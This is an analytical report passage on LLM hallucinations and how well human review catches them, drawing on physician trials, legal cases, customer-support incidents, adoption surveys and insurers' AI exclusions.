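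Even a lawyer who looks up a cited case can miss an invented quotation if the case is real and on the right subject. In a lawsuit over mass layoffs by the Trump administration, a lawyer named Greaves filed a motion drafted with AI that contained invented quotations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that he had reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability" but had not checked the quotations.

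Thorough checking is a burden even for a large law firm. Stanford HAI reports that Paul Weiss tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard measures of its value. The firm found that reviewing the answers took so much work that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure.

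## Whether human review catches the errors

Organisations that use LLMs usually respond to worries about hallucination by promising that a person will check the output. Such checks have failed in several known cases, including one at Sullivan & Cromwell, where the firm's general citation review missed the errors. Successful checks don't make the news, so these cases can't show how often review works. Experiments can measure this by giving people advice with known errors and recording how they respond.

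### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six fictional patient cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources, or ignore them. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

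| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

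The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a trial with a similar design. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the ratings of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations,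 though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This suggests that reviewers do better when something shows them where to look. But the three rating models can only help if they detect the error. They might fail to flag a misconception that all the models had learned from similar training data, and a green light would then make the wrong advice more convincing.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who didn't. A classification program could barely distinguish the two groups, which is evidence against doctors simply copying the chatbot's output. However, nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

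### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The errors in these trials were deliberate, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied real mistakes by CORA, a RAG system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

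Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the tool clearly helped on balance.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. When the physician thought none of the sources supported CORA, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought at least one source did, she kept her own answer in only 8 of 23.

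These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch answers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using grounding as a safeguard, because a reviewer who misreads the source may end up more confident in a false answer than one who never opened it.

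The published figures also imply that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, more than the physicians got right with its help. This is a common pattern. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies but on average did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Two randomised trials of physicians described in *AI Consilium* (2026), one with GPT-4 and one from 2026, found that physicians working with AI did not automatically beat AI alone. People evidently reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. In a hospital, though, a doctor can examine the patient, which gives her a better basis for overruling the software than a written test question does.

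### What makes a false statement pass

Imagine a ten-line medication list in a hospital summary. One line reads "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, started 14 March for atrial fibrillation", but the record says that doctors considered this blood thinner and decided against it. Several things protect the false line:

- **Fluent wording.** It reads like something a doctor would write, so nothing makes the reader stop.
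- **Specific detail.** People rarely invent a date and a dose, so these suggest that someone copied them from a record.
- **Correct format.** It has the same order and abbreviations as the lines around it, and 5 mg twice daily is a normal dose of this drug.
- **True surroundings.** The other nine lines are right. A reader who checks three lines at random has a 70% chance of missing the false one, and three correct lines will make her trust the rest.

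People seem to rely on such cues. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users of language models, and 58% of those who had experienced hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign. Participants mentioned answers that were inconsistent or contradicted common sense, but the apixaban line has neither fault. Participants can't report hallucinations they didn't notice, so such surveys probably overstate how often false statements look wrong.

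The evidence is stronger for some cues than for others. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that an apparently supportive citation is a powerful cue. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some of the explanations contained errors. Direct evidence is weaker for fluency, the cue people mention most often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language worsens automation bias but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

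A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract law cases. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7% of them, often by applying rules that a later amendment had replaced, and it rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

### Why rarer errors may get less attention

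Checking takes attention, and people direct their attention to where they expect problems. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, which explains automation bias this way. A doctor who has checked 49 correct summaries has learned from experience that checking is a waste of time. If she skims the fiftieth and misses an error, she may never find out, and so never learn to check more carefully.

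*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the reader | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
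| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, not an LLM. Every radiologist saw the ten correct ones first, so the study can't show how much those ten contributed to the result. It does show that expertise gives only partial protection.

Bad experiences seem to make people check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, law students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had met none. These ratings are self-reported, and the cause could run either way, since careful students would also find more fakes. But if people learn to check mainly by getting caught out, they will have fewer chances to learn as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same worry, that people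 might stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough.

The trials probably underestimate this problem. In both Pakistani trials, half of the cases contained an error, so an alert physician had several chances to become suspicious. She would have far fewer if only one case in 50 contained an error.

### Customers and other people without training

Customers have less expertise than doctors and less reason to check. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed existing research on how people respond to hallucinated information from AI advisers, in a *Current Opinion in Psychology* article that Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, announced in October 2026. They distinguish three responses that researchers often confuse. Skepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification means consulting another source, and reliance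 means using the answer in a decision.

TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes what appears to be the same review, and also distinguishes between checking an answer and checking it successfully. Warnings about hallucination had weak and mixed effects. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they don't show at which step people failed.

The difference matters to a company choosing a remedy. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that she has 14 days to return a coat when she has 30. She may doubt the answer, search the company's website, find a 14-day limit that applies only to electronics, and conclude that the chatbot was right. She needed a link to the rule for coats, because a warning could only have prompted her to doubt the answer, which she already did.

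Many people don't consistently check AI answers. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026* (2026), 89.5% of respondents accepted at least part of the responsibility for checking them, but 70.1% said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. The second figure may overstate the problem, because F-Secure sells security software and "sometimes" could include people who sensibly check only the answers that matter.

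Wrong advice can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

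When participants were rewarded for right answers and penalized for wrong ones, they followed the AI's advice less and declined to answer more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Seeing a model's confident guesses apparently makes people more likely to guess themselves.

### Scout and other ways to make checking cheaper

Telling people to be careful has limited effect, so some developers try to make checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Scout, a tool built at Duke Health in North Carolina, answers staff questions about a patient by searching the whole medical record. It attaches a citation to every claim, and for claims taken from notes it shows the relevant passage on an "evidence card" beside the answer.

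In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed ten realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for specialists to discuss. They did five with Scout and five with only the ordinary record system, and a random draw decided which set came first. Participants were told to verify Scout's work, so their completion times include checking. Senior physicians then graded the results without knowing which ones were produced with Scout.

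| | Record system only | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Workload score (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Participants' rating of their own performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Scout's users finished 37.6% faster. On a scale of 0 to 10, graders scored their work 0.84 points higher for completeness, and the differences in accuracy and relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The accuracy result rules out a loss of more than half a point, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

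Participants nevertheless thought they had done slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find information themselves know the material better and so feel surer of it. This lower confidence may be useful if it keeps people checking, but it could fade as they get used to the tool.

Nobody in the trial planted errors in Scout's answers or counted how many of its real errors the participants caught, though that measurement matters most for the safety argument. The final work was as accurate as before, which could mean that people corrected the errors or that there were few to correct. Gao and colleagues also excluded staff who already knew the patients, and a doctor who knows her patient would need less time with the ordinary record.

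A manual check of five of Scout's outputs suggests that errors were rare. An automated judge flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of those had support in the record and two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four were wrong, for example because they relied on outdated information. That is only about 2% of the claims, but nearly one error per output. Since most of the flagged claims had support, the similar automated count of errors in Stanford's ChatEHR may also have been too high.

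Lawyers have benefited from similar designs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that uses highlights and citations to help people review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. In a randomised trial, the tool made reviewers faster and more accurate. The paper also describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time, perhaps because a reader may have to check a summary against the original text, which highlights lead her to directly.

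These methods depend on having something to link to. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of non-existent references in research papers, points out that citations are among the easiest hallucinations to detect, because each refers to a definite object that software can look up. Factual claims in a clinical note have no comparable index, though Scout partly compensates for this by using the patient's record as one.

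### When checking is worth the time

Whether an LLM saves time after all this checking depends on a simple sum:

net gain = time saved − checking time − (error rate × share missed × cost of a missed error)

The chance that a document goes out with an error that matters is the error rate multiplied by the share missed. The error rate is the share of documents that contain such an error, and the share missed is the proportion of those errors that the reviewer doesn't catch.

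As an illustration, suppose a draft saves a doctor 10 minutes, she spends 7 checking it, 2% of drafts contain a serious error, and she misses 30% of those. If a missed error costs 60 minutes to put right, the net gain is

10 − 7 − (0.02 × 0.3 × 60) ≈ +2.6 minutes

If a missed error does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, perhaps because a patient needs further treatment, the result is 10 − 7 − 6, a loss of 3 minutes per draft. The break-even point is 500 minutes per missed error, a little over eight hours.

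A doctor in a hurry might check for only 2 minutes and miss 90% of the errors:

| Cost of a missed error | 7-minute check, 30% missed | 2-minute check, 90% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| 1,000 minutes | −3.0 | −10.0 |

A quick check is better than a slow one when errors do little harm, but much worse when they do serious harm. The doctor may not notice this, because she saves eight minutes on every draft, while the harm from missed errors is rare, appears much later and is often left for someone else to deal with. A hospital that measures only minutes per note will therefore tend to reward quick checks even where slow ones are needed.

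By the same formula, a more accurate model can reduce the serious errors that get through even if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose the new model cuts the rate of serious errors from 2% to 0.5%, but reviewers relax and miss 60% of them instead of 30%. The share of drafts sent out with a serious error still falls, from 0.6% to 0.3%. Lower vigilance would cancel this benefit only if the errors that got through were at least twice as harmful on average as before, which is possible because reviewers catch the obvious errors first.

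Few organisations know these numbers. People's estimates of the time saved are unreliable, as the MedAgentBrief pilot showed. Scout's trial measured the first two numbers together, as a gain of 3.6 minutes per task after checking. The share of errors that reviewers miss is the hardest to measure, because an organisation has to plant errors or have somebody repeat the review.

### Whether checking cancels the savings in legal work

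Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, believes that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need for manual checking. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that AI output has no built-in connection to the facts and that nobody can see how the AI reached an answer. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so they have to check everything it produces. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls his claim about net value a hypothesis, and he does not present measurements of the time involved.

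LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an LLM that does legal research that would have taken ten hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which the article estimates could take eight hours or more. That is about 19 minutes per case, which is reasonable for a long decision but far too much for a short one she already knows. If each case took five minutes, she would finish in about two hours.

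The best reply is that a careful lawyer would have to read the cases anyway. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so AI changes where they check but doesn't create the duty to check. If a lawyer would have read the same 25 decisions after finding them herself, using AI adds no reading time except what she spends on fake or irrelevant cases.

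Slaw weakens this reply by adding that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, so reading them would be new work. In the comments, a reader who has practised for more than 30 years objected that confirming a case doesn't exist can take a long time, and that a lawyer must also look for what the AI left out. Free citation databases have made it much quicker to confirm that a case doesn't exist, but looking for omissions still means repeating some of the research.

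The law students' trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, is better evidence than either side's reasoning. AI World reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the six tasks, and Vincent AI added few if any hallucinations. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* gives a similar range, 34% to 140%. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with a net value near zero. But the students did not answer to a client or judge, and may not have checked everything as thoroughly as Yuvaraj thinks a lawyer must.

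His argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) suggests that when checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer can break up the task and use AI only for the parts she can verify. An email to a client about facts she already knows takes a minute to check. But she has to search for later decisions herself to confirm that none has overturned the case she wants to cite, which is the work she had hoped to avoid by using AI.

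## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The four uses differ widely in what a reader can check an AI's statement against, which mostly determines how long checking takes. They also differ in who is likely to notice an error and who suffers its consequences. The table compares one prominent case from each use.

| | Medical records | Customer support | Financial analysis | Legal work |
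|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case** | London patient's false diabetes diagnosis | Air Canada's refund rule | Bing's summary of Gap's results | *Mata v. Avianca* |
| **Cause** | Unknown | Unknown, and perhaps no LLM was involved | Unknown | Probably missing knowledge, a leading request or both |
| **Was the source at hand?** | Unclear, because the document is unpublished | Yes, on another page of the website | Yes, in Gap's published results | Not in the prompt, but real decisions are public |
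| **Who could check, and at what cost?** | Staff, by opening the original document; the patient, if he saw the entry | Staff, in minutes; the customer, by following a link | Any reader, in seconds for a number but longer for its label | Anyone, in minutes |
| **Who bore the loss?** | The patient, who had a brief worry and a needless invitation | Moffatt, then the airline | Nobody, as far as is known | The airline, the court and the fined lawyers; perhaps Mata |
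| **Could the harm be undone?** | Yes, once somebody noticed | The money, after 15 months, but not the trip | The figures, but not a trade based on them | The filing, but not the wasted work |

### Why the causes remain uncertain

Of these four cases, *Mata* has the fullest public record of what the user typed. Even there, someone would have had to ask the same version of ChatGPT neutral questions to tell the two likely causes apart. In the other three, the record lacks the documents the software received, its instructions, or both.

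This limits what a buyer can learn from an incident. In the London case, nobody outside the companies involved can tell whether Annie received an unreadable scan or a sample letter. A check for unreadable scans might have prevented the false diagnosis if the cause was a bad scan, but it would not have caught a sample letter.

Experiments provide better evidence about causes, but they show only that a cause can produce an error. A similar error in a hospital or bank may have had a different cause.

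Most of the false statements were typical of their setting, like Cursor's device limit and the blood tests in Ontario's notes, so a reader who judges by plausibility will tend to accept them.

### Who noticed the errors

In most of the known cases, somebody outside the organisation exposed the error. The London patient knew he didn't have diabetes, Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cited decisions, and an independent researcher compared Bing's figures with Gap's. These cases can't show how often internal review works, but they suggest that people find errors when they have both a reason to doubt a statement and something to compare it with.

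Errors in court filings are easier to catch than errors in medical records, because the opposing side pays lawyers to look for weaknesses in a filing and the decisions it cites are public. Nobody in a hospital has a similar job. This probably helps explain why Charlotin's database has more than 2,300 court cases, while the public evidence on false entries in medical records consists largely of audits and individual stories. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to which use is most dangerous.

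How hard it is to check an answer also varies within each use. Anyone can find out in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but recognizing a misread holding takes an expert. A search will show that a profit margin was invented, but not that a real one has the wrong label. A customer can't check an answer if the true policy is in a manual only employees can read.

A false diagnosis can last for years because each new reader has little reason to question it. Suppose a patient has two appointments a year, and each gives a one in ten chance that somebody notices the error. The chance that it is still there after five years is

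(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. The one in ten is invented, and a patient who reads his own record would improve the odds considerably.

### Who paid for them

The first person or company to suffer from an error had usually not chosen the software. The London patient didn't select Annie, and Avianca didn't ask anyone to use ChatGPT. Courts later moved some of the cost back to the organisations and lawyers responsible, but only where somebody discovered the error and pursued it. An organisation that doesn't pay for the errors it misses has less reason to check carefully.

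Financial firms and their regulators disagree about who should be responsible for harm. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. Firms more often preferred to decide case by case. The survey, supported by the British government, covered 628 firms, AI vendors and regulators.

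### Adoption despite the risk

The strongest evidence against calling hallucination a major obstacle is that organisations have adopted LLMs anyway. In medicine, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 28% of the 1,342 American physicians who answered the question use AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024. The association's headline figure, that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, is less reliable because it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

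Use of AI scribes is growing too. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used scribes or similar voice tools, up from 20% the previous April. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 Canadian clinicians registered for the national scribe programme within two weeks, and that the programme has since supported over 11.5 million patient encounters. Participants at the institute's June meeting heard about the errors in Ontario's test but still generally considered under-investment in healthcare AI a greater risk than wider adoption, provided safeguards keep pace. They agreed that human review remains necessary.

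Lawyers report even higher use, though the surveys cover AI in general. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on a survey with more than 700 respondents. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least once a week. Legal research was among the main uses, even though AI tools have repeatedly invented cases.

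Financial firms are further along in using AI for customer support than for analysis. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 27% had fully deployed AI for customer support and 46% were piloting or developing it. For investment research, the figures were 18% and 34%.

Companies across industries are shifting customer service spending towards AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 199 customer service leaders and found that their AI spending had risen 38% while their overall budgets had grown 2%. But customers' use of companies' own chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022, according to Gartner research reported by IT-Online. Gartner attributes disappointing results from customer-facing AI more to a mismatch with customers' expectations than to the technology's limits.

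In a survey of 3,566 customers, Gartner (2026) found that they were about three times as likely to use a third-party AI tool as a company's own chatbot to resolve a problem. This could make policies invented by a chatbot harder to deal with. A general chatbot may not have access to the company's current rules, and a customer who relies on it can't easily argue, as Moffatt did, that the company made the false statement.

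These figures show that hallucination hasn't kept LLMs out of the four fields. They don't show that the tools are safe, because an organisation can adopt software whose errors it doesn't notice. Hallucination may still confine LLMs to work that a professional can check. Only 7% of financial firms had fully deployed AI for professional financial advice, and Law360 reports that lawyers still use it mainly for "surface level" tasks such as summarising documents. The Cambridge researchers likewise found deployment concentrated where "the risk of error is bounded".

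The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that "hallucinations are not a problem on their own". It argues that law firm partners don't expect perfect work from junior colleagues either, and that AI should be judged by how quickly a professional can turn its draft into a correct result. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools, but the argument is reasonable for a lawyer with the time and training to verify a draft. It doesn't apply to a patient or customer who receives an answer without that training.

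A policy of reviewing every AI draft also works only if organisations know which tools their staff use and which drafts came from AI. The institute surveyed more than 1,500 professionals in law, tax, risk and government. More than half used public tools such as ChatGPT for work, yet only 40% said their organisation used generative AI, so some were probably using tools their employer had not adopted. Ontario's auditors found something similar in the public service, where unapproved AI websites had a usage rate of 94% and approved tools about 6%.

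### What organisations name as the barrier

Surveys disagree about how much inaccuracy holds organisations back, and the wording of the question seems to explain much of the disagreement. Five of them give a fair picture:

- **Several industries:** McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations.
- **Finance:** The Cambridge survey asked 342 financial firms about risks. Bloomberg polled more than 100 senior decision-makers at its own conference in London, according to InPublishing's *Bloomberg releases poll results*. Hebbia, which sells AI tools to financial firms, surveyed over 500 banking and investing professionals for *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, and CFOtech UK reports the barriers they named.
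- **Law:** The software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025, as LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes. The D.C. Bar reports what was slowing their firms down.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Most common answer | Share naming inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Relevant risks | Inaccuracy, 74% | 74% |
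| Bloomberg | Main concern when using AI | Hallucinated facts or wrong numbers, 50% | 50% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Top risks | Data privacy, 74% | 70% |
| 8am | What slows adoption | Data security, 46% | 39% ("lack of trust in results") |
| Hebbia | What prevents firm-wide use | Data security, 29% | 16% |

Respondents rank inaccuracy first or a close second in surveys about their concerns, but they rank data security first in surveys about what holds adoption back. The Cambridge survey found the same kind of difference within one group of firms. Although 70% considered hallucination a top risk, the barrier to adoption they named most often, at 40%, was the availability and quality of their own data. Bloomberg presented its result as proof that inaccuracy is the biggest barrier in finance, but it had asked respondents about their concerns.

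One explanation is that staff can deal with inaccuracy by checking the output, but checking can't fix a leak of client data. Among Hebbia's respondents, 71% said AI had made their research faster, yet 59% manually rechecked most or all of its output. Hallucination takes up these firms' time, but a survey of barriers won't capture the extra work if they have already accepted it.

In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, professionals who thought generative AI should not be used for their work gave reliability and accuracy as their main reason.

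Physicians consider accuracy together with privacy and liability. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. When asked to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust, 31% ranked clear liability rules first, more than chose any other measure.

Cost is a smaller constraint. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and about one in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

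All of these surveys measure opinions, and most of their sponsors sell AI products or advice. Together they offer little evidence that hallucination is the main thing delaying adoption. They can't test Tonmoy and colleagues' claim about safe deployment, because a firm that considers data security its biggest barrier to adoption may still be using a tool that makes dangerous mistakes.

### How insurers have responded

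Insurers have a financial reason to estimate the harm from AI errors, and several have decided not to cover it. The law firm Fenwick explains that business policies used not to mention AI, so a policy for software failures might also have covered an AI's mistakes. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, reports that the broadest of them is starting to appear on policies.

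The exclusions apply to general liability and product liability insurance. One of them, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for "personal and advertising injury", could matter to a company whose chatbot makes false claims about somebody, because this type of injury includes defamation. A second, also the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from product liability policies. The third removes cover for all three kinds of harm from general liability policies.

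None of this would have affected Moffatt's claim, because paying too much for a ticket is a purely financial loss. The same is true of an investor misled by a wrong profit margin or a client who loses a case through bad legal research. The standard exclusions therefore don't change the coverage of most losses in customer support, finance and law. They could apply if a false entry in a medical record led to a physical injury, although the claim would usually go first to the doctor's malpractice policy.

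The insurance exclusions also don't depend on whether the AI was wrong. The wording excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which could include harm from an accurate answer. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* links the new forms to lawsuits over copyright and harmful chatbot conversations as well as faulty content. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence of how insurers view hallucination in particular.

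Some insurers have gone much further. W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, such exclusions have reached errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. The exclusions could leave a financial adviser or consultant without cover for a false statement in a client's report. PYMNTS also cites The Information's finding that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies.

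PYMNTS interprets the exclusions as a sign that insurers can't price the risk. That is plausible for a technology with a short history of claims, and insurers who can't price a risk don't necessarily expect heavy losses. But AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Other companies see a business opportunity in this gap. Independent Agent describes a policy from Testudo, a startup that arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The policy is designed to pay for other people's financial losses from misstatements in a business's AI output, which would include a chatbot's false refund rule. It also covers defamation and bodily injury. Testudo planned to insure businesses that use other companies' AI, but not yet the developers who sell it. Munich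 Re and Armilla have also introduced AI cover.

Testudo's co-founder, George Lewin-Smith, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately, though he had an obvious interest in that outcome. If exclusions become common in professional policies, a firm that uses AI will have to buy separate cover or pay for missed errors itself. This could slow adoption in medicine, where cover under standard malpractice insurance is already one of physicians' main requirements for using an AI tool.
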